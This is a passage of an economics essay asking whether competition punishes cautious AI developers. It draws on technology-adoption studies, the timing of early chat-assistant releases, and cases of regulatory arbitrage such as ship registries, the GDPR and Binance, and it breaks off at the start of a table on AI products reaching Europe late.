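Finance can slow selection because an efficient firm may be unable to borrow enough to expand, while an inefficient one may have a rich owner who covers its losses. Friedman treated such outside support as an exception, but it is common in AI. The support can end suddenly, though, and a cautious developer that loses its investors' confidence could fall behind much faster than its sales figures suggest.

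Imitation also keeps weaker firms in business. In the four-country study, the movement of jobs between existing firms typically accounts for a tenth or less of an industry's productivity growth, and improvements inside firms account for nearly all the rest. Most surviving inefficient firms have time to improve before rivals replace them. A cautious firm can copy its rival's better software, but it can't remove the cost of human review without dropping the review.

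### Will selection be faster for AI?

A programmer whose application sends text to a model and receives text back can often switch quickly to another developer's model by changing a few lines of code. The original developer therefore lacks much of the protection that switching costs give an inefficient manufacturer.

Businesses nevertheless seem to switch AI suppliers less than they could. In mid-2025 the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders at companies building products with AI. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing.

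Market shares still moved a great deal. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. The ratio of OpenAI's share to its rivals' combined share fell from 1 to a third in about a year and a half, which corresponds to a growth gap of about 0.7 a year. At that rate, a firm with half the market would have a tenth of it after three years.

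In a fast-growing market, shares can change a lot even when few customers switch suppliers. New customers have no supplier to leave, so they can choose whichever model is best at the time. Existing customers can also add a second supplier without dropping the first. A developer's existing customers may therefore protect its share much less than they would in a mature industry, where most of next year's sales will go to this year's customers.

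These figures show that a developer with a worse product can lose share in a year or two, whether caution or something else made the product worse. They don't show that the market punishes caution. Anthropic gained the most over that period, probably because programmers liked its models, while paying for safety measures that some rivals lacked.

Differences between products slow selection among AI developers, as they do among carmakers. On OpenRouter, open models were much cheaper for about a year before they gained much share. A modest price difference may therefore move few customers, while a clearly better new model moves many at once. If so, a safety measure that adds 5% to a developer's price threatens its market share less than one that delays its best model by six months.

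Selection may also be slower for companies that use AI to do a whole job. A client switching between the invoice firms has to connect its accounts to the new software, give it authority over bank payments, and test whether it handles unusual invoices correctly. Switching takes more work when the AI system is allowed to do more by itself. AI could eventually reduce this work too, if software agents can move the accounts and run the tests.

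Hickey's model gives a rough idea of the possible effect of faster switching. A mature high-tech firm in the 2000s grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly if it was 10% less efficient. If this gap was small only because customers were slow to switch, and AI let them reconsider every three months instead of every three years, it would rise to nearly 10 points. The less efficient firm would then fall from half the market to a tenth in about 23 years instead of nearly 280. The true acceleration would be smaller, because the more efficient firm would still have to hire people, raise money and obtain computing power to serve the new customers.

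Faster switching would also make it easier to win back lost customers. If the cautious firm found a cheaper way to review payments, or its rival sent a client's money to a fraudster, customers could return within months, provided the firm still had the money and staff to serve them.

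## What early and late adopters of new technology gained and lost

Few records show how careful a firm is, but many show when it bought a new machine or began paying for new software. Firms that waited can serve as a rough stand-in for cautious ones, though most waited for reasons other than safety, such as being too small to afford the technology or doubting that it worked. A cautious firm may also adopt early and then spend money on checks, as the invoice firm with reviewers does. It uses AI just as its rival does, so an economist would count both as adopters. The difference between adopters and non-adopters therefore probably overstates what a careful adopter loses to a bold one.

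### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing selected parent lines. American farmers could first buy this seed in large quantities in the early 1930s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded about 15–20% more per acre than older varieties. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6% of corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940 (Griliches, 1957, *Hybrid Corn*). The log odds of the hybrids' share rose by about 1.0 a year, as fast as in the last column of the table of falling shares.

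Adoption followed an S-curve in nearly every state, but the curves started at different times, rose at different speeds and levelled off at different heights. Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit.

Farmers in parts of Iowa and Illinois had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Most of that lag came from the supply of seed rather than farmers' choices. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the areas where they would sell the most seed. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

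Once hybrid seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. A 15–20% increase added 7.5–10 bushels to an acre that had yielded 50, but only 3–4 bushels to an acre that had yielded 20. Almost all farmers tried hybrids on part of their land before planting all of it. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30–60% of the acreage because they weren't profitable on the poorer land, so farmers there who never switched may have lost nothing.

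Griliches gives no figures for what late adopters lost, but his yield data allow a rough estimate. A farmer in good corn country who waited five years to plant hybrid corn lost the equivalent of three-quarters to all of one year's crop, minus the extra cost of the seed. The farmer may also have sold at a lower price, because other farmers' hybrids had increased the supply. But late adopters got the full gain in yield from their first hybrid harvest. The yearly loss from waiting stayed level, and neighbours who had already adopted could use their extra income to gain market share only by finding more land.

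### Robots in Spanish factories

A factory can take its competitors' customers more easily than a farm can take its neighbours' land. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that began using robots between 1990 and 1998 had over 50% more workers in 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never used robots had over 20% fewer.

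That comparison covers only about 100 firms, and it can't show that robots caused the difference. The firms that bought robots were already larger and more productive, so they might have grown faster anyway. Koch and colleagues deal with this in three ways:

- They compare each firm with itself before and after it adopted robots, which removes any advantage that it always had.
- They estimate each firm's chance of adopting from its earlier sales, growth, productivity and other characteristics. They then give more weight to adopters that looked unlikely to adopt and to non-adopters that looked likely to, so that the two groups resemble each other.
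- They check whether firms were already pulling ahead four years before they reported using robots.

With the first two adjustments, robots raise output by almost 25% within four years and employment by about 10%. Because the survey collects data on robots only every four years, the output gain could have taken up to seven years.

In the third check, the reweighted comparison, future adopters already had about 7% more output than expected. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, but it is more than half as large as the immediate effect of adoption in the same calculation. So some of the 25% may come from firms that bought robots because they were already expanding.

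Firms without robots lost jobs and output as robots spread through their industry. Koch and colleagues estimate that if robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots would lose about 10% of their jobs and 11–13% of their output. They found only weak evidence that more of these firms closed. The estimated losses were no longer statistically significant when they measured the spread of robots by the number installed in each industry instead of by robot users' share of sales.

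Productivity at firms without robots did worse than at adopters until 2007, but markedly better between 2007 and 2014, after the financial crisis began. The study doesn't follow late adopters separately, but its estimates combine firms that adopted robots at different times over more than two decades, so the gains were probably not limited to early adopters.

### Robots in French factories

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studies 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots in those years, but these were mostly large firms and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) rose by about 20% more than that of similar firms. The difference is about 9% when larger firms are given more weight.

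To estimate what happened to competitors, the economists used the fact that many firms sell in several industries. For example, two firms may both make mainly metal parts, but one may also sell furniture and the other car components, where more of its rivals use robots. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's markets held by robot users was associated with 2.5% less employment and 2.1% less value added. The value-added estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 5% to a gain of 1%.

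Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for each firm's initial size, productivity, industry and location, but they acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to buy robots, so their results are associations. The results still show why an adopter's growth can mislead a government that wants to know how a technology affects a whole industry. Adopters hired more people, yet a 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption was associated with 3.2% fewer jobs across the industry, because competitors lost more jobs than adopters added.

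### Companies that invested in AI before ChatGPT

In the 2010s, using AI usually meant hiring specialists to build systems that made predictions, such as which customers would buy a product. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used job histories and job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists American companies employed, then compared changes in each company's AI workforce with its growth from 2010 to 2018. Companies whose AI workforce increased by one standard deviation more had 19.5% more growth in sales and 18.1% more in employment.

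Babina and colleagues found no unusual growth before companies invested in AI, and sales began to rise only two or three years afterwards. This makes it less likely that successful companies just had more money to spend on AI. Some companies had also long hired from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, before businesses had much interest in the subject. When AI became useful, those companies could find specialists more easily, and they grew faster too. This is evidence that investing in AI caused the growth, provided that graduates of these universities didn't help the companies grow in other ways.

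The growth came mainly from new products rather than from cheaper production. The companies obtained more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker didn't rise measurably. Companies that were already large benefited much more, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated, which is some evidence that an early lead helps a company extend it. But total sales among listed companies also rose in those industries, so adopters probably didn't grow only by taking customers from others.

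### Generative AI in company accounts

Since ChatGPT, companies have been able to adopt AI by buying a subscription, so a late adopter no longer needs a team of specialists to begin. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments within firms. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials at a large online retailer. The effect on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3% increase, depending on what the AI did and how good the retailer's existing methods were. These trials show that AI can raise sales in parts of a business, but not how much faster the whole company grows than its rivals.

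Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, look for effects of AI adoption in the accounts of 13,331 listed firms worldwide. They count a firm as an adopter once its managers have described real uses of AI in two consecutive quarterly investor calls. They pair 1,296 adopters with non-adopters from the same sector that had similar size, growth and profits.

Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue grew about 1.75 percentage points a year more slowly than matched firms' revenue. Since then it has grown 0.7 points a year faster, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 points slower to 2.4 points faster. Adopters' employment now grows 0.7 points a year more slowly. Rice and Guerrini think that early adopters paid for data, software and reorganization before they saw any benefit. Firms that waited until 2022 may have avoided some of those costs.

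*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines workforce records with payments that 21,559 American firms made through Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had 10.2% more staff over the first two years, while the rest showed no detectable change. To reduce selection bias, the economists compared heavy spenders with firms that had not yet started but later became heavy spenders.

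The two studies cover different businesses. The gains among Ramp's customers were concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies, while Rice and Guerrini's sample consists of listed companies in every sector. A firm that expects to expand may also buy more AI for that reason, before it hires anyone. More staff doesn't necessarily mean more sales. Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject, and two of the three economists work there.

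The effect on productivity looks modest. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimate that AI adoption raises labour productivity by 4% in European firms. They use the adoption rates of similar American firms to separate the effect of AI from other differences. Estimates for American high-tech plants in the 2000s imply that a lead of that size would add 0.3–0.9 percentage points of growth a year. OODA Loop's *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* reports that medium-sized and large firms gain most, and that adopters have not cut jobs in the short run.

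Nine in ten executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) saw no impact from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3% a year. The estimates cover very different kinds of AI use, and managers may not notice a small improvement among everything else that affects a company.

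### How fast the gaps grow

The table converts these results into yearly growth gaps and shows how long each gap would take to cut a non-adopter's share of a two-firm market from 50% to 10%. The row for mid-sized American companies comes from the National Center for the Middle Market's *AI Adoption in the Middle Market Isn't About Experimentation*, a survey in which revenue grew by 12.9% in a year at companies that used AI and by 5.8% at those that didn't.

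| Adopters | Growth gap, log points a year | Years to fall from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, Spain | 0.03–0.06 | 39–69 |
| Robots, France | 0.02–0.04 | 54–117 |
| AI specialists, US, 2010–18 | 0.02 | 99 |
| AI users, mid-sized US companies, 2025 | 0.06 | 34 |
| AI users, listed companies since ChatGPT | −0.01 to 0.02 | No clear gap |

The 2010–18 row compares companies one standard deviation apart in AI investment. The survey has the largest gap, partly because it doesn't adjust for the kinds of company that use AI, and only 151 of its roughly 1,000 companies said they didn't use AI. If AI caused all of the survey's 7-point difference, non-users would be in serious trouble within a decade. The studies that compare similar companies found smaller, less alarming gaps.

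The last column also assumes that each gap continues for decades, which none of the studies shows. If a robot raises a factory's output by 25% once, the factory's competitors lose share for a few years and then stop losing it, and they can also buy the same robot.

There are some signs that the gap between early adopters of generative AI and other companies is widening. In Kharazian and colleagues' data, the heavy spenders' lead in staff grows over the two years after adoption. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, by June 2025 were generating nearly four times as much text with it by March 2026. But heavier use doesn't necessarily mean faster growth, and these customers were larger and spent more on research than other listed companies to begin with.

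None of these studies of generative AI measures market share directly. The closest evidence is Babina and colleagues' finding on concentration, which comes from a period when companies needed scarce specialists to use AI. Small firms can buy a subscription more easily than they could hire those specialists, although a large firm may still have more data to use it on. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, find that companies patent more after adopting AI, and that the effect is not concentrated among larger companies.

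### Who released a chat assistant first

Chat assistants are a more direct test of caution, because two companies held back a product partly for safety and a competitor released one. Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021, but offered the public only limited demonstrations, starting in August 2022. Google's managers told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in the company far more than they would harm a start-up. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it.

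OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, and Google released its assistant, Bard, a week later. Both came out less than four months after ChatGPT, although both companies had had a working model for much longer than that.

ChatGPT became the product that most people thought of first within four months. OpenAI reported that it had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Google's assistant, which it renamed Gemini, had 650 million monthly users in October 2025 and about 750 million a few months later. Monthly figures include more occasional users, so comparing them with ChatGPT's weekly figures understates ChatGPT's lead. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT had about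 600 million monthly users and Gemini had 350 million.

The market for business use developed very differently. The table gives estimates by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, of what businesses spend on access to language models.

| Developer | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |

Both companies that had held back gained share, and most of OpenAI's loss came before mid-2025. The same reversal appeared in total revenue a little later. OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) rose from about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion a year later, while Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion. That is a growth gap of about 1.0 a year in favour of Anthropic, which had been more cautious in 2022.

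In April 2026 Anthropic reported annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, while OpenAI had recently reported about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so these figures don't establish which was larger. But revenue on that scale is strong evidence that the early delay had not crippled Anthropic.

### What the delay cost Google

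Google lost its chance to introduce the public to chat assistants, and some of its best researchers. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on its chatbot and wanted to release it, left in 2021 to found a competitor, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and bring both of them back. The payment covered more than their return, but it gives some idea of how expensive it can be to frustrate researchers who want to release their work.

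Google had commercial reasons to wait as well as safety concerns. A chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results and left less room for advertisements. Google, unlike OpenAI, also had a profitable search business to protect. Even a company unconcerned about harmful answers might have hesitated, so caution can't account for the whole delay.

Google's best-known loss came from hurrying. In February 2023, an advertisement for its assistant, Bard, showed it making a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. Revenue from search, Google's main business, still rose from $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025, or 11% a year, despite fears that the business would collapse.

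By November 2025 Google had caught up in technology as well. Its Gemini 3 model did so well that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Google's managers had reportedly declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. Google could recover because it had invented much of the underlying technology and had its own AI chips, enormous profits, and billions of people already using its search engine and phones. A smaller company that waited as long might have run out of money before it caught up.

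### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic probably gave up some of the consumer market by not releasing Claude in the summer of 2022. If it had released Claude then, people might now use Claude's name for chat assistants in general. But releasing first doesn't guarantee success. Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the American public in August 2022, and few people remember it. That November, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew the public demo after three days of complaints about invented facts.

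Anthropic was also a small company with far less computing power than OpenAI, which had Microsoft's support. It would have struggled to serve 100 million people even with a better product. Releasing the first Claude earlier might have attracted investors sooner, but nobody can tell how much of ChatGPT's success it would have captured.

Anthropic's later rise is due more to programming than to its caution in 2022. Its models became popular with software developers from 2024, and in 2025 it released Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests programs. Developers compare models often and can measure whether the code works, so a late entrant with a better product can win them over. Someone who asks a chat assistant for recipes has less reason to try another one. The same delay of a few months could therefore do lasting damage among consumers but very little among businesses.

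Customers' habits may also explain why Google gained on OpenAI faster in model quality than in number of users, even though it had far more money and a familiar name. A cautious company that can't afford a long campaign to win back consumers has more reason to worry about a delay than one that sells to businesses.

Anthropic held back Claude because it feared that a release would speed up competition between developers. This didn't delay the competition for long, because ChatGPT set it off about seven months after Anthropic had trained its model.

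## How much business moves to places with looser rules

Google and Anthropic chose to hold back their chat assistants in 2022, but governments can also require caution by law. Such a law holds back all the companies it covers, so none of them gains on the others by being less cautious. But some may avoid the law by moving to a country with looser rules or adopting a legal form that is less regulated, which is called *regulatory arbitrage*. If many do, the cautious country loses business and some of its control.

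### When moving pays

Suppose a country requires human approval of large payments, and one of the invoice firms considers leaving. Let r be what the rule costs the firm each year, m the one-off cost of moving, and v the yearly profit it makes from customers in that country. If the firm expects to lose a fraction q of that profit because the country shuts it out, moving pays within T years when

(r − q · v) · T > m

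A rule might cost a firm $1 million a year in a country where its customers bring in $4 million a year in profit. If moving costs $3 million and the firm expects to lose a tenth of that profit, it gains $0.6 million a year by moving and recovers the moving costs in five years. If it expects to lose a quarter, the lost profit cancels the savings and it never recovers those costs.

How much business moves depends heavily on what the law applies to. A law on factories applies only inside the country, so a firm can avoid it by moving its factory abroad and shipping the goods back. But if the law covers everything sold to the country's residents, a firm that moves must still comply or give up those customers, and leaving makes sense only if r is larger than v.

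Companies differ in all these amounts, and many have leases or contracts that keep them from moving for years. Business therefore usually leaves gradually, and the share formula can convert the loss into a yearly growth gap.

### Ships that change flag

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, whose flag it flies and whose laws cover its safety, its crew and much of its taxation. An *open registry* accepts ships with foreign owners. Switching registries costs very little. The owner files some paperwork and pays a fee, and the ship can keep carrying the same cargo between the same ports.

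Open-registry ships cost 12–27% less to operate than those of traditional fleets, mostly because their crews are cheaper, according to the Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020*. In 1973, for example, the wage bill for a small cargo ship was 40% lower in a low-wage country than under the Norwegian flag (Tenold, 2000, *Changes in the Distribution of the World Fleet, 1970-87*).

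Open registries had 5% of world tonnage in 1950. By 2025 the ten largest had 55%, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025). That rise corresponds to a growth gap of 0.042 a year. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone had about 45% of the world's carrying capacity at the start of 2026.

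The pace varied. The table's first row comes from early reports by UNCTAD (the UN's trade and development body), the second from a later UNCTAD report, and the last two from inforMARE's *Size and Composition of The Merchant Fleet*.

| Period | Open registries' share | Growth gap a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1969 | 10% to 17% | 0.04 |
| 1970–1982 | 22% to 29% | 0.03 |
| 1980–1991 | 26% to 35% | 0.04 |
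| 1991–2001 | 35% to 54% | 0.08 |

The rows don't join up exactly, because some sources measure the size of ships and others their carrying capacity, and they count different registries. The acceleration in the 1990s appears in other data too. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *World Open Registry Trends, Oceangoing Self-Propelled Vessels of 1,000 Gross Tons* (2011) uses a wider definition that includes Singapore and Norway's second register, and its figures imply a gap of 0.085 between 1990 and 2001. Since then the share seems to have changed little. (Some sources give about 70% today, but they count every ship that flies a foreign flag.)

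Dividing the long-run gap of 0.042 by the cost advantage gives a selection intensity of roughly 0.16–0.35. This is similar to the estimates for young American high-tech manufacturers, even though a ship can change its country of registration far more easily than a factory can win a rival's customers.

The pace was slow partly because many governments did not let owners leave. Tenold also notes that some governments kept ships at home with grants and generous tax allowances, and that before the 1970s freight rates were high enough for owners to profit even with expensive crews. Demand for shipping collapsed after the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979. Between 1970 and 1987, the share of the world fleet registered in the rich countries of the OECD fell from 64.5% to 34%, partly because of open registries and partly because Asian countries built up their own fleets.

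Norway relaxed its rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Fewer than a tenth of the ships that Norway sold into open registries in the 1970s stayed under Norwegian management. In the 1980s more than half did, so many of these sales changed little more than the ship's flag.

Countries lost a much smaller share of the shipping business than of ship registrations. According to UNCTAD, owners in the United States, Hong Kong, Greece and Japan held 73% of the open-registry fleet in 1982. Greece still has the largest fleet by ownership, though ISL counts only 789 ships under its flag. European owners control about 36% of the world fleet, but only 16% sails under European flags. When owners register ships abroad, their home country keeps the head offices and many of the profits, but its government can no longer set the rules on board.

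A country with loose rules can lose ships in the same way. Political trouble in Liberia helped drive shipowners to other registries between 1979 and 1982, when Liberia's fleet shrank by 20.7 million tons of carrying capacity and Panama's grew by almost 19 million. New registries such as Vanuatu and the Cayman Islands then joined the competition, and Tenold reports that fees stayed low and standards fell.

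### How ports recovered some control

A ship that changes its flag can still be inspected in the ports where it unloads. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). The agreement now has 27 members, whose inspectors check whether visiting ships meet international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions (Paris MoU, 2026). They can hold a ship in port until its owner fixes the faults, and ban repeat offenders. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*.

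In the formula, inspections raise q, the profit an owner can expect to lose by choosing a lax flag. They also give registries a reason to compete on quality. The Paris MoU ranks flags by how often inspectors detain their ships and uses the ranking to judge which ships are risky, so a poorly ranked flag raises costs for every owner who uses it.

The largest open registries now do fairly well in port inspections. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) places Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas, Malta and Cyprus on its white list, the best of three categories. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.2% of inspections of Marshall Islands ships led to a detention, compared with 4.4% for Liberia and 5.9% for Panama. Norway's rate was 1.3%. The ten flags on the black list include Tanzania, with 29%, and Cameroon, with 32%. These percentages don't adjust for ship age or type, so they can't show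 how much of the difference comes from the flag.

DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* describes the result as a race to the middle. Ports, unions and international organisations pressed open registries to raise their standards, while traditional maritime countries created second registers with somewhat looser rules to keep their shipowners, so the two groups' standards moved closer together.

Ports recovered much more control over safety than over taxes and wages. An inspector can detain a ship for a broken fire door, but not because its owner pays little tax or hires a cheaper crew on terms that meet the international minimum. Some owners also avoid the system altogether by flying a country's flag without its knowledge, and Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* reports that the number of such ships is growing. The International Maritime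 Organization is preparing guidelines on registration, partly to deal with such fraud, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), but the guidelines will not be binding.

### Why few factories followed

In the 1970s, many people expected polluting factories to move to poor countries with weak environmental laws. Economists have looked for these *pollution havens* ever since and have mostly found small effects.

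Early studies compared places at a single point in time and usually found that strict rules didn't deter factories. Smita Brunnermeier and Arik Levinson explained why in a 2004 review, *Examining the Evidence on Environmental Regulations and Industry Location*. A region with good ports and skilled workers attracts factories, becomes polluted and then passes strict laws, so strict laws and factories appear together. Studies that follow the same places or industries over time avoid much of this problem and tend to find a moderate deterrent effect.

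Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), one of the best-known studies of this question, covers American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. Imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 industries hit hardest, the increase in net imports that Levinson and Taylor attribute to regulation was more than half of the total growth in trade. Rema Hanna's 2010 study of American multinationals found that tighter air-pollution rules led the affected companies to raise their output abroad by about 9%, but the companies didn't favour poor countries when they expanded.

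Battery recycling is a clearer case. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, car battery recycling shifted toward Mexico. The new limit was expensive to meet, and used batteries are easy to truck across a border. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen documented the shift in 2022 and found that babies born near the Mexican plants were more likely to have a low birth weight.

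Most industries have less to gain from moving than shipping does, and moving is harder for them. Pollution control has typically cost American manufacturers less than 1% of their sales, while a shipowner can save 12–27% of operating costs, and moving a steelworks means building a new one. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found in 2005 that the industries that pollute most are often the least mobile, because their plants are expensive and their products are heavy. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in a 2017 review that environmental rules have small effects on trade, jobs and plant location, mostly in a few energy-intensive industries, and that transport costs, raw materials and nearness to customers matter more.

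Companies could also clean up instead of leaving. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, mainly because factories made the same kinds of goods with less pollution.

Firms respond more strongly when they can move without losing customers. American air-quality law sets tighter rules for counties with dirty air, and a company can avoid them by building in a nearby county with clean air, where it keeps the same currency, courts and customers. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson estimated in 2000 that the tighter rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries there by 26–45%.

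### The EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018, and limits how companies may use personal information. It covers anyone who handles EU residents' data, so an app developer gains little by moving to California. Economists have therefore looked for products and investment that disappear from Europe, as well as companies that leave.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, so the lost apps included some that people would have found useful. Using a model of how people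 choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the researchers estimate that the law would eventually cut consumers' benefit from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

The study compares the store before and after the law, without a control group of unaffected apps. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that such apps are hard to find because the law applies worldwide. University of Oxford researchers (2022) argue in a response that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that developers no longer updated, and it was also acting against copied apps and apps without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar fall. Europe brought in less than 18% of the revenue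 in Google's store.

Other evidence suggests the law still had some effect. In October 2019 Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey missed developers who had given up entirely, but it relied on developers' own explanations. The true loss of apps is probably well below a third, though a precise figure would require Google's records of the apps it removed.

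Venture capital can move more easily than an app's users can. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared changes in investment in young EU companies with changes in the United States over the same period. They first estimated that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States. The journal version, summarised by INFORMS, covers almost a year after the law took effect, adds a comparison with the rest of the world, and also finds a large fall in deals.

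These comparisons could err in either direction. American start-ups with European customers must obey the same law, which makes the estimated effect too small. But American venture investment boomed in 2018, which makes Europe look worse for reasons unrelated to privacy.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2019 and finds that American investors made fewer deals in the EU, especially with new companies and those that depend on data, and turned to companies nearer home. They also made more of their remaining investments jointly with European investors, which offset part of the decline. A revised version by Jin and colleagues adds that American investors became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone. A young company can therefore lose an experienced adviser even if it still raises the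 money.

The EU's 2018 privacy law can't explain most of Europe's shortage of venture capital. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Europe lagged the United States long before 2018, and over the past decade venture investment has averaged 0.2% of economic output in the EU and 0.7% in the United States.

The law also initially shifted the remaining business toward the largest suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* follows more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside firms that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Janßen and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, note that the reduction in use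 was temporary.

### Binance

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how fast a company can grow when it can move easily and keep its customers. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in July 2017. China banned such exchanges two months later, and Binance moved to Japan. After a warning from Japan's regulator in 2018, it announced a move to Malta, whose regulator later said it had never licensed Binance. For years Zhao said Binance had no headquarters.

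Binance became the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world by trading volume within about six months of its launch. Its rival Coinbase had started in San Francisco five years earlier and had spent much of that time getting licences from American states. Binance offered far more currencies and asked many customers for little more than an email address. It also had lower fees and a popular product, so looser rules don't explain all of its growth.

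American law applied to Binance because it had American customers. It said publicly that it excluded them, but according to the Justice Department it helped its most valuable American clients hide where they were. Changpeng Zhao, its chief executive, told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". On November 21, 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transfers and sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, leave the United States and accept outside monitors. Zhao resigned and later served four months in prison.

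Regulators calculated that Binance had earned about $1.35 billion in fees from its illegal American business. The penalty was about three times that amount. On those fees alone, before costs, the scheme would have been worthwhile if Binance had put its chance of being caught below about 31%. The incentive was actually stronger, because large American traders made the exchange more attractive to everyone else.

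Binance's share of ordinary cryptocurrency trading fell from about 55% at the start of 2023 to about 30% in December, according to the data firm CCData. Most of that fall came before the guilty plea, while American regulators were suing the company, and part of it came from Binance's decision in March to start charging fees on most bitcoin trades. Coinbase didn't take over the lost business, and its share of worldwide trading stayed in single digits. Other offshore exchanges competed for Binance's customers, including OKX, which pleaded guilty to similar charges in February 2025.

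The penalty changed Binance's behaviour more than its rank. It was still the largest exchange in 2025, with about 300 million registered users. President Trump pardoned Zhao that October. In December Binance, which had once claimed to have no home base, gained a licensed one when the regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial centre gave it full approval. Coinbase kept its place in the American market and joined the S&P 500 index of large companies in May 2025. A compliant firm can stay profitable for years in the market that its licences protect, even if a less-constrained rival becomes much larger elsewhere.

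### AI products that reached Europe late

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, wherever their developer is based. As with EU data protection law, a developer can avoid the rules only by keeping its product out of the EU. Several developers have temporarily done this.

| Product | US release | First EU release | Delay |
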